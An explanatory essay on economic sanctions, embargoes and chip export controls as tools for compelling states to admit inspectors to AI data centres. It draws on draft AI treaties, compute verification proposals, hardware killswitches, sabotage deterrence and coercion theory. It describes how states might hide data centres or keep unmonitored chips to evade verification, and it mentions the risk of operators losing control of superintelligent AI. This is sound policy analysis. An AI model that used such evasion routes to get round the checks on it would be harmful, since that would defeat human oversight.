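# Economic sanctions and embargoes as a means of enforcing AI transparency

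## What sanctions and AI verification involve

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that one or more states impose on another to change its conduct or limit what it can do. Governments have used them against wars, coups and nuclear weapons programmes. Several draft agreements on advanced artificial intelligence would also use them to get foreign inspectors into a country that develops powerful AI in secret.

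Those drafts address a situation in which a government, or a company under its protection, trains AI systems in buildings that no outsider may enter. Other governments worry that the systems could help someone make a biological weapon, or that the operators could lose control of them. They want to know how large the systems are, what they can do and whether anyone has tested them, but they have no right to inspect them. They can spy, negotiate, use sanctions to make the secrecy expensive or, in the extreme, threaten force.

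Any state could be the target of such sanctions. American writers mostly have China in mind, but the United States leads in AI, and a group of countries worried about hidden AI would have at least as much reason to want to inspect American data centres as Chinese ones.

### The instruments

The state or group that imposes sanctions is called the sender, and the state under pressure is the target. A sanction can restrict access to money without stopping any goods. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union and its partners froze the Russian central bank's reserves but left most trade alone.

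An embargo is a ban on trade with a target, either in all goods or in one class of them. The United States has kept a near-total embargo on Cuba since 1962, while the UN Security Council's 1977 embargo on South Africa covered only arms. An embargo on AI chips would also cover only one class of goods.

An export control requires a licence to send certain goods, software or services out of a country. It is narrower than an embargo because officials can approve one buyer and refuse another. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips in November 2026, as the L.A. Times reported in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users before they get the chips. Sellers also need extra licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American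 officials think buyers are more likely to pass chips on.

A blockade is the use of armed force to stop traffic to or from a target, as when the British navy blockaded Germany in the First World War. People sometimes call a severe embargo an "economic blockade", but a state that refuses to sell is using its own freedom not to trade, while international law has traditionally treated stopping other countries' ships as an act of war.

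Secondary sanctions penalize firms or banks in third countries for dealing with the target. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened foreign buyers of Iranian oil with exclusion from the American financial system. Many European companies then pulled out of Iran, even though their own governments still supported the agreement.

### Coercion and denial

A sender can use any of these measures for coercion or denial. In coercion, the sender tries to make the target change a decision by stating a demand, attaching a penalty to refusal, and promising to lift the penalty if the target complies. In denial, the sender tries to deprive the target of the means to act, whatever it decides, so no demand or promise is needed.

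The same export ban can be used for denial or coercion. The L.A. Times reported that American officials say their chip controls are not up for negotiation with Beijing. The controls are therefore a form of denial, because China could do nothing to get them lifted. The ban would become coercion if Washington announced that licences would resume as soon as inspectors entered a named list of Chinese data centres.

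Denial and coercion call for opposite tactics. Denial works only while the goods stay out, so the sender should cut off supply early and without warning, before the target can build up stocks, and keep it cut off for as long as it objects to what the target might do with the goods. A coercive threat works best when the sender never has to carry it out, so the sender has to give warning and keep supplying something it can threaten to withhold. That threat is weaker if the target has little interest in buying. The most advanced AI chip that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and in November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for it as the Chinese try to build their own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A threat to stop those sales would probably put little pressure on China.

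Denial alone cannot produce transparency. A state with fewer chips may build weaker AI, but outsiders still don't know what it is doing with the chips it has. Inspectors can enter only if the target state decides to admit them, so a sender that wants inspections has to use coercion. Denial may still be useful as a fallback when coercion fails.

### Why inspectors would follow the chips

Verification means that others check whether a state is doing what it promised or declared. In AI, the usual thing to check is compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, most of it in specialised chips in data centres. Chips are easier to track than code, which can be copied in seconds, or know-how, which people carry in their heads. They are physical and expensive, they come from very few firms, and training a leading model takes a great many of them.

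In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because a hidden data centre may be hard to spot and engineers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only uses of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, which excludes ordinary university laboratories.

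Baker and colleagues divide verification into the computing a state declares and the computing it does not. For declared computing, inspectors must confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims, and that the models have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, they must confirm that known data centres have no unexplained spare computing time, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a scattered stock of chips large enough to matter.

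A target would have to grant inspectors several kinds of access. They would start with a list of declared data centres and permission to visit them. They would count the chips there and, in Scher and Thiergart's scheme, install security cameras so that no chips leave unnoticed. To learn how the operator uses the chips, they could rely on security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, or sensors that measure their power use. They would also want to interview engineers and managers and to protect staff who report violations. Finally, they would need access to sites that the state did not declare, through what arms-control negotiators call a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice and at another party's request.

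The evidence about use is the hardest part. Inspectors have to compare the computing that the chips could have done with the computing that the operator declares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre holds 10,000 AI chips. Over 90 days they can supply at most 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours. The operator declares jobs that used 20 million, and the inspectors confirm that the jobs were real, perhaps by rerunning parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust. That leaves 1.6 million chip-hours for anything hidden, equivalent to about 740 chips running the whole time, which Baker and colleagues would consider too few to worry about. But ten sites with the same gap would leave the equivalent of 7,400 chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could link sites of around 5,000 chips each for one large training run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data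 centres too.

Much of the equipment for AI verification does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and cable-based methods until researchers make substantial progress, while interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could begin at once, and that more access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement reached before the technology improves would therefore require the target state to grant more access, which would give it more to fear.

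Verification would expose a considerable amount of sensitive information. An inspector needs the code and data to rerun a job, and a tap on the cables may pick up pieces of the model. The trained model is an AI company's product, so a thief who copies it has most of what the company spent its money on. Military secrets are also at risk. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can run their AI on the same sort of chips, interviews let foreign officials question the people who build it, and a full list of sites with chip counts could be used to choose targets in a war.

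Some verification designs would reveal less to inspectors. One that Scher and Thiergart favour wires chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building to check the wiring, but they would not need to read the code.

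For the purposes of sanctions, a state is non-transparent when it refuses inspectors access to sites, records, equipment or staff. Refusing access does not prove that it is hiding anything. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, officials may presume that a state which won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and that an AI agreement could make non-cooperation itself a breach. Either approach requires an agreement, and none now in force obliges any state to let inspectors into its AI data centres. The secrecy that China, the United States and others practise today therefore breaks no treaty, and a sender that imposed sanctions over it in 2026 would be punishing lawful conduct.

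### The diplomatic position in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, were talking about AI but hardly about inspection. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, leading American AI companies, called for a slowdown coordinated with China. US President Donald Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry both dismissed the idea, according to *Urgent calls from OpenAI, Anthropic for an AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026). Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that the two sides had not yet agreed even on how to test models or which ones to test.

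Later that month Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had held the first session of a new AI dialogue, and the two sides set the next for 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). An incident channel lets officials warn or question each other after something has gone wrong, but it gives neither side a right to inspect what the other is doing.

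Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards on television that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries would keep AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had given a narrower assurance in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

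TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. Monitoring would be hard even if both governments cooperated with inspectors. The methods for checking large-scale computing, such as counting chips and measuring power use, hardly help because they can't show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely pressed a button.

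Specialists disagree about whether the dialogue should address verification at all. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit it to a modest exchange of technical practice and avoid anything like arms control. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in August that the United States use the talks to prepare verification measures. Five days after Shenzhen, researchers from both countries published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the options into oversight, mathematical or technical proof, and built-in infrastructure. They consider some methods more mature than others and want more research and testing.

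The underlying dispute is over whether either power's promises on AI could be trusted. Sceptics of a slowdown argue that the United States could hold back and never know whether China was doing the same. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* presents this argument in order to rebut it. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, is a prominent opponent of binding rules on AI, but his published objection is different. In a post of 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that China is "very unlikely to join a global agreement". He did not discuss whether outsiders could check China's compliance if it did join.

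In July, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defence think tank, published nearly the opposite view, that Beijing is keen on AI arms control because it intends to cheat. NIPP argues that the rule of law would keep the United States largely compliant, while Communist Party members would make sure that China did not comply. Sacks and NIPP can't both be right about what Beijing wants, and the purpose of sanctions depends on which view is correct. Sanctions would have to push China to negotiate if it won't join an agreement, or respond when it refuses inspectors entry to a site if it would sign and then cheat. NIPP is predicting Chinese conduct by analogy with the Versailles Treaty and Soviet arms control. Its prediction is a reason to insist on intrusive inspection, but falls well short of showing that inspection would fail.

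American compliance can't be assumed either. Trump and the leaders of six American AI companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", under which each company "should" put four layers of controls and audits in place. Nothing in it legally compels them to change what they do, according to a former US government negotiator writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Trump spoke of "a tremendous self-policing aspect". For these six companies, any American promise of restraint to China would rest on that page, which gives foreign inspectors no right to check whether the promise is kept.

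## How draft AI agreements would use sanctions

The most detailed plans for enforcing an AI agreement with sanctions come from outside government. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published two draft treaties. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), came out in November. The two drafts share most of their wording but differ in who makes the decisions.

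Both drafts aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone works out how to do it safely. MIRI expects that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, so the drafts demand much more than transparency. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. They would let inspectors monitor runs above 10^22 and would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites. To persuade a state to join, the threat of sanctions would have to outweigh both the loss of its leading AI work and the burden of admitting inspectors.

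### From a complaint to sanctions

Suppose Canada and the United States have both joined, and Canada suspects the United States of running a hidden data centre. Under Article XI of either draft, Canada notifies the United States and the agreement's governing council. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If Canada isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection under Article X. If Canada has credible information, it can also skip the complaint and request an inspection directly.

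Once the council calls for the inspection, the United States has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, officials from other member states may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". Under Article XII, these cover cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, governments must first try other measures, such as trade or asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

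MIRI took much of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues cut that to five days because AI moves quickly. They hope a timetable of hours and days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting alone.

The timetable does not cover the sanctions themselves, and neither draft specifies when they start, what they include or what would end them. Since the council can only call for sanctions, each member would decide for itself whether to take part. MIRI's *Summary* of the November draft reserves cyber and military operations for cases where other methods are ineffective, but nobody has set a test for when sanctions have failed. The rules are more exact for protective actions such as air strikes, because a state that takes one must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions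 under which it will stop.

### Who decides

The book draft gives the council fifteen seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five, and the other members elect the remaining ten by region. Eight votes are enough to order an inspection, and nobody has a veto, so a majority could send inspectors into the United States or China over that government's objection.

In the November draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and it can act only if both agree. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. In the Canadian example, the United States would vote no, so the 24-hour deadline would never begin and the United States would not have refused anything it was obliged to allow.

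Scher and colleagues accept this because they doubt that a great power would join an agreement against its own interests. To compensate, their draft lets the United States and China each run a separate verification effort through its intelligence services, and requires the agreement's technical staff to share everything they learn with both. American and Chinese inspectors must also both sign before any training run above the lower threshold begins, so each country can block these runs at the other's declared data centres. This requirement does much less to prevent training at a hidden data centre, where no inspectors are present to refuse approval.

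In both drafts, any member may take protective actions without a vote, as a last resort, if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The council reviews the action afterwards. Under the November draft, China would thus need American consent to inspect a suspected American data centre, but could bomb it without that consent if these conditions were met.

### Is refusing an inspection enough?

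Under the book draft, a state that keeps inspectors out of a building for more than 24 hours has broken Article X, so the council could find a violation and call for sanctions without any proof of what was inside.

Refusing an inspection under Article X would not be enough to justify force, because Article XII leaves Article X off its list of articles whose violation can justify protective actions. A government would need separate evidence that the refusing state was working towards superintelligence. Both drafts presume that purpose when someone trains an AI system above the limits without permission, but not when a state refuses to open a site. Article XII does list Article VII, which covers routine monitoring of declared data centres. Expelling inspectors from a known site would therefore come closer to justifying force than keeping them out of a suspected secret one, although the secret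 site is more worrying.

MIRI's commentary goes further than its treaty language. In a post on cheating, MIRI imagines frightened leaders telling another country to accept monitoring or see its AI infrastructure destroyed, and calls this "verification at gunpoint". In that scenario, the leaders would act because the country had failed to prove its innocence. Negotiators who agreed with that standard would have to write it into Article XII, since a government accused of hiding something would read the list of articles closely.

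A non-party has no duty to admit inspectors under either draft, though the council can ask it for information and members may spy on it. It faces trade restrictions from the start. Under Article VI, members must refuse by default to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them, and they would need permission to sell it other advanced chips. Scher and colleagues add that members could stop non-parties from renting chips over the internet. MIRI has since proposed bans on importing their AI services and restrictions on their raw materials, with broader sanctions if those don't work. A state that leaves the agreement must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of chips.

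This chip ban is a way to coerce non-members into joining. Members must accept inspectors, but they can expect approval when they buy chips. The drafts promise nothing as clear to a member that has broken the rules and wants to make amends.

### Fixing the penalties in advance

MIRI assumes that the United States and China will lead. Another 2025 proposal, which assumes they won't, describes what middle powers (countries too weak to compete in the AI race themselves) could do together. According to the proposal, these countries otherwise have little choice but to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins. The proposal would leave the technical rules to a verification scheme like MIRI's and use economic pressure to make all countries, including the superpowers, join it.

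Members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research outside the verification scheme and a penalty for crossing each one. From the start, they would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict AI services from non-members. As a non-member's research grew more dangerous, members would tighten these controls, then impose targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence.

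The fixed schedule is meant to make the threat predictable. A government that knows the penalty for crossing a line can take it into account beforehand, whereas under MIRI's drafts it might reasonably hope to talk the council out of sanctions. Because the penalties increase gradually, members can still threaten a harsher one after imposing the first. Members would also impose each penalty together, so a superpower that wanted to retaliate would have to spread its retaliation across all of them.

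The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. The drafters judge that a group of this size could put real pressure on a superpower and could form without one. Until then, governments could sign to show each other that they were willing, without provoking the United States or China while the group was still weak. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia could not bring the agreement into force by themselves, because they have more than enough GDP but only about a tenth of the world's people. The EU and India together would narrowly meet both requirements.

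The thresholds measure size, which is a rough guide to leverage over AI. A group that included the Netherlands, where ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, would have much more leverage than an equally large group without it. It is also uncertain whether enough countries would sign, since the United States could press them one at a time to stay out.

Red lines are also hard to draw. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for AI that does AI research would work. One complained, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Large technology companies were already using AI to write a good part of their code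 when MIRI wrote its drafts, so they would have immediately broken a ban on all AI help with AI research. A more sensible line would have to depend on how much of the work AI does, which outsiders can't measure without access.

The penalties respond to dangerous research, which is a serious weakness if the aim is transparency, because a secretive state hides the evidence that would trigger them. Refusal of access would be a much better trigger, because everyone can see whether the inspectors got in by the deadline. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement treat non-cooperation as a breach, and this rule would fit easily into the middle-power schedule.

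### What members would gain

Both plans also offer rewards. The main reward in MIRI's plan is supervised access to compute. Members may own AI chips and keep running existing AI systems on them as long as inspectors can check how they are used, and countries with few chips could use the coalition's for work such as medical research. MIRI would have the founding members pay for most of the early monitoring and give poorer countries technical help, because the cost would otherwise be large for a small economy. The middle-power plan relies more on trade. Each new member enlarges the market that outsiders lose access to, and its drafters hope that superpower rivalry will eventually help the coalition, since whichever superpower joined first could help isolate the other.

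These rewards should appeal to a country that wants AI services and has no hope of leading the field. They offer little to the United States, which already has the chips and, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, would be giving up its technological lead. In exchange, it would get confidence that China had stopped too. That confidence would matter a lot to a government that fears superintelligence, but very little to one that expects to build it first and control it.

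A state that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it may, in MIRI's words, "dash for the finish line". The middle-power draft concedes that a superpower that thinks total victory is close may accept even full economic isolation, expecting it to be temporary. By that reasoning, sanctions have to come early, while governments still doubt that they can win.

### Would rational states need enforcement at all?

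Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a treaty against superintelligence would need little enforcement. A race to build it could start a war between great powers, the winner might lose control of what it built, and even a controlled superintelligence could let a few people take over the country that owned it. A rational government that understood these risks would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected others to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by cheating, whatever the other does.

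In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer should get 2 and the other 0. Their printed table has these two values reversed, which must be a slip, because holding back would then always be the better choice and there would be no dilemma. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back earns 10p points on average, and racing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

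The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If a government thinks winning alone would be worth 9, it will hold back only if p is above one half. If it thinks winning alone would be worth 10 or more, no amount of trust is enough, and proof from inspectors that the rival had stopped would only confirm that the government could win alone. Sanctions could in principle help by making victory less valuable. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake, and a loss of trade looks small compared with that threat.

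The paper also describes a rational state that races to build superintelligence. The state sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. Changing its mind would require bringing the 20% below 10%. Inspections in China might do that, but a fine or an embargo on the racing state would not. The paper makes a stronger case for giving inspectors access than against enforcement, because it shows why frightened governments might welcome inspectors but leaves open what to do about a confident government that refuses them.

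### Rules built into the chips

Governments could also avoid relying on sanctions by building the rules into AI chips. A secure component in each chip could check what the chip was doing and block work that broke an agreed limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how governments might use such chips to assure one another that their AI projects would not upset the balance of power or undermine any country's nuclear deterrent.

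Hardware could also make an embargo take effect faster. An ordinary export ban stops new chips but leaves the target with those it already has. Scher and colleagues suggest making chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so that the others could stop approving a state's chips if it left the agreement. They also mention "mutual killswitches", with which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's large groups of chips. Their draft agreement requires neither. It does allow the council to shut chips off remotely, but the council needs both countries' consent, so each could veto the shutdown of its own chips.

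A state that believed it could win would try to keep some chips without locks. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its agreement, and expects the most advanced controls to take years to develop and secure. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote checks would hold up if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, because an owner could, for example, decline to install the necessary software. Inspectors would therefore still have to find the chips and check them for tampering. A state would find the locks harder to escape if it had accepted them years earlier and built its whole AI industry on locked chips, but it would have to agree to them before it became confident of winning.

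### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) expect states to break any treaty banning AI capabilities unless it is backed by force, because militaries want those capabilities and, without verification, each side would assume that the other was still developing them in secret. They propose deterrence by sabotage instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They reason that if every great power expects its rivals to disable any project that could give it permanent dominance, none should think such a project worth attempting.

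In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe how the sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of AI models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. They think the threat alone might make governments avoid provocative projects. But the threat gives nobody the right to enter a site, and a government that fears sabotage has a good reason to hide its sites, because a data centre is easier to sabotage when the attacker knows where it is. The government would have a reason to open them only if its rivals promised not to sabotage inspected sites and it believed them.

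Sabotage has one advantage over sanctions against a state that expects to win: it can destroy the means of winning without changing that state's mind. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises doubts about how long this advantage would last. Rivals may be unable to do enough damage to a well-protected project, and better chips and algorithms would make later projects harder to stop. Each attack could also start a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival, and people willing to take that risk may not be much deterred by a cyberattack.

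MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) treats this last point as decisive. It predicts that some powerful governments or companies will want superintelligence so badly that no threat can deter them, and concludes that others must make it physically impossible for them to build it. Against such a state, sanctions can only support this strategy of denial. The essay also describes a scenario in which either the United States or China is fairly sure that superintelligence would be fatal, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. Economic pressure is more likely to work on the hesitant government, because it has not yet decided to pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences.

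## When the threat of sanctions leads a government to accept inspectors

A government that is still undecided will compare what sanctions would cost it with what it would lose by letting inspectors in. A small model makes the comparison explicit. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its five terms for a dispute over AI:

- S is the loss that sanctions would cause the target.
- p is the chance that the sender imposes the sanctions, and keeps them in place, if the target refuses.
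- a is the chance that the sender lifts the sanctions, or never imposes them, if the target complies.
- V is the value to the target of developing AI without restrictions.
- E is the cost to the target of exposing its secrets to inspectors.

A target that refuses keeps V but expects to lose pS, which leaves it with V − pS. A target that complies gives up V and bears the cost E. It may also suffer the sanctions anyway, with probability 1 − a, so it ends up with −E − (1 − a)S. Complying is the better choice if

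−E − (1 − a)S > V − pS,

which rearranges to

S(p − (1 − a)) > V + E.

The term p − (1 − a) is how much complying reduces the risk of sanctions. If p is 0.8 and a is 0.6, the target faces an 80% risk if it refuses and a 40% risk if it complies. Complying lowers the risk by 40 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the sanctions would cost the target more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times V + E. If a rises to 0.9, complying lowers the risk by 70 points and the multiple falls to about 1.43. If p + a is 1 or less, complying doesn't reduce the risk, and no sanction is large enough to make it worthwhile.

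### Compelling a state to act

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone do something, as distinct from deterrence, which is meant to keep someone from starting. A government can deter by announcing a penalty and waiting, but to compel, it usually has to start inflicting the penalty and continue until the target gives way. It therefore needs a penalty that it can bear for that long itself. An embargo that the sender's own exporters would force it to drop after six months has a low p, even if everyone believes that it will begin.

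One of Schelling's examples is close to an embargo. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of north-west Italy against their allies' wishes, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. Withholding supplies was too passive to start a fight, and the threat worked because the army depended completely on them.

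De Gaulle also knew exactly what would end the pressure, and anyone could see whether his troops had left. A demand to cooperate with inspectors is much less definite, because the sender can always ask to see one more building or set of records. Schelling thought this vagueness typical of compellence. A sender can reduce it by naming the data centres and kinds of access it wants and stating in advance what it will not ask for.

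Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. For AI, the deadline would have to leave a government enough time to list its chips and prepare its sites for inspection, but not enough to finish the AI system that worries other countries.

A government that accepts inspectors under threat of sanctions may have to keep admitting them for years after the first visit. Schelling argued that when compliance takes this long, the country making the threat needs a pledge or hostage from the target, or a threat it can renew. A renewable threat helps to keep inspectors in the country, but the target also knows that the sanctions could be brought back on some other pretext.

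### Punishment after compliance

Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the victim of a threat must believe "that he can avoid the pain or loss if he does comply". Later scholars often assumed this condition was met, reasoning that sanctions also hurt the sender, so it would have no motive to continue them once it had got what it wanted.

In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2024) argues that targets have good reasons to doubt that compliance will bring relief, and that even severe and credible threats can fail as a result. He calls this the assurance dilemma, because what a sender does to make its threat more believable can make its promise of relief less so. Suppose a parliament makes sanctions automatic and requires a new vote to lift them. In the model, p, the chance of sanctions if the target refuses, might rise from 0.8 to 0.95,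 while a, the chance of relief if it complies, falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Compliance would then reduce the risk of sanctions by 35 percentage points instead of 40, so the sanctions would have to be larger to have the same effect.

A government may doubt that accepting inspectors will bring relief from sanctions, partly because the countries imposing them often want several things at once. According to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), South African government documents show that leaders in Pretoria expected no relief if they gave way on nuclear weapons, because the pressure over apartheid would continue. A government that faced one set of chip controls over AI inspections, a territorial dispute and human rights would have the same problem. Pauly recommends attaching a separate penalty to each demand, so that the target gains something by meeting one of them.

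The negotiator may also lack the power to lift the sanctions. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's ability to lift sanctions on Russia over election interference. Foreign partners can also keep their own sanctions in place after the main sender has settled. A larger coalition usually increases *S*, but each new member with further demands may reduce *a*. Pauly recommends that the sender show the target that it can control or sideline such members.

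A target may also fear what its compliance would reveal. If inspectors found a large data centre the sender hadn't known about, the sender might conclude that its first demand had been too mild. Pauly suggests that senders share what they already know, as the United States and Britain did in negotiations with Libya, so that the target sees that complying won't incriminate it. For AI, this would work best on a government that feared punishment for past secrecy. It might backfire with one that was still cheating, because a list of the sites the sender knew about would also show which ones remained hidden.

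Targets also have to worry about whether a deal will last, as the American exit from the Iran nuclear agreement showed. Pauly thinks immediate relief matters more than permanent relief, and that a target may accept a bargain that could later break down, provided it expects the sanctions to end when it complies. This is less reassuring for AI, where a state that stops development for a few years may never catch up.

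*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might not deter it once AI had made it far stronger. Its leaders or their aims might also change. Both problems would make American promises to China less credible if the United States demanded inspections in China while continuing to develop AI itself. China would find the promises easier to believe if both sides opened their data centres, because it could then see whether the balance of power was about to shift.

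Equality between the two sides also helps because, as Pauly points out, states of similar power can punish each other for breaking a bargain. Their promises are therefore more credible than a strong state's promise to a weak one. If either the United States or China were the target, it could retaliate against a sender that took its concessions and kept the sanctions. But the target could also retaliate earlier, which would reduce p.

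### Why allies yield earlier than adversaries

Drezner (1999) argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* that the outcome of sanctions depends heavily on whether the two states expect to clash again. A state that gives in loses more than the point at issue, because its adversary may exploit the concession, or the state's new reputation for yielding, in the next dispute. In the model, that loss belongs on the right-hand side, alongside V and E.

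Paradoxically, the same expectation of future conflict makes senders more willing to impose sanctions. They will accept a costly deadlock with an adversary because they too care about the next dispute. They threaten an ally with sanctions only when these would cost them little and the ally much more, but the ally is then more likely than an adversary to concede.

In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel until it froze new settlement building in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the election the following June. Yitzhak Rabin's new government accepted the American terms in August. Iraq conceded much less in those years under the heaviest sanctions of the century. The comparison fits Drezner's theory, although the change of government in Israel also contributed to its concession.

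Many successful threats may be hard to observe. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) reasons that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should do so before they begin, since waiting only adds to its losses. The sanctions that governments impose would then fall mainly on targets determined to resist. Counting only these cases would make sanctions look less effective than they are, which complicates any statistical test of how often they work.

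Governments tend to keep threats over security secret, so Drezner tested this idea on American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment. Targets conceded significantly more when the dispute ended before sanctions were imposed. He argues that the comparison holds because these demands also interfere with a country's domestic laws. But letting foreigners inspect military computers is a different kind of concession from changing a fishing rule, so the finding is only indirect evidence about inspections.

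If Drezner is right, a quiet threat to withhold chips might be enough to get a small country to open its data centres to inspectors, if it depends on the country making the threat and trusts it. But the United States and China expect to be rivals for decades, and either would see accepting inspectors under threat as a lasting gain for the other.

In Drezner's model, rivals end up in prolonged sanctions when they expect further conflict and can't divide the thing in dispute. Inspection is fairly easy to divide, because negotiators can bargain over the number of visits, the sites and the notice period, so there is some hope of a settlement even between rivals. But they can still fail to agree on an issue that can be divided. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving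 the Negative*). They failed to close that gap or settle their other differences, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

### How much is unrestricted AI worth?

A government will think V is enormous if it expects the most advanced AI to let it get its way against every other state indefinitely. Patell and Guest call it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, because a state would also have to be safe from unacceptable retaliation. Some target governments' leaders may still believe it is possible, and they will act on that belief.

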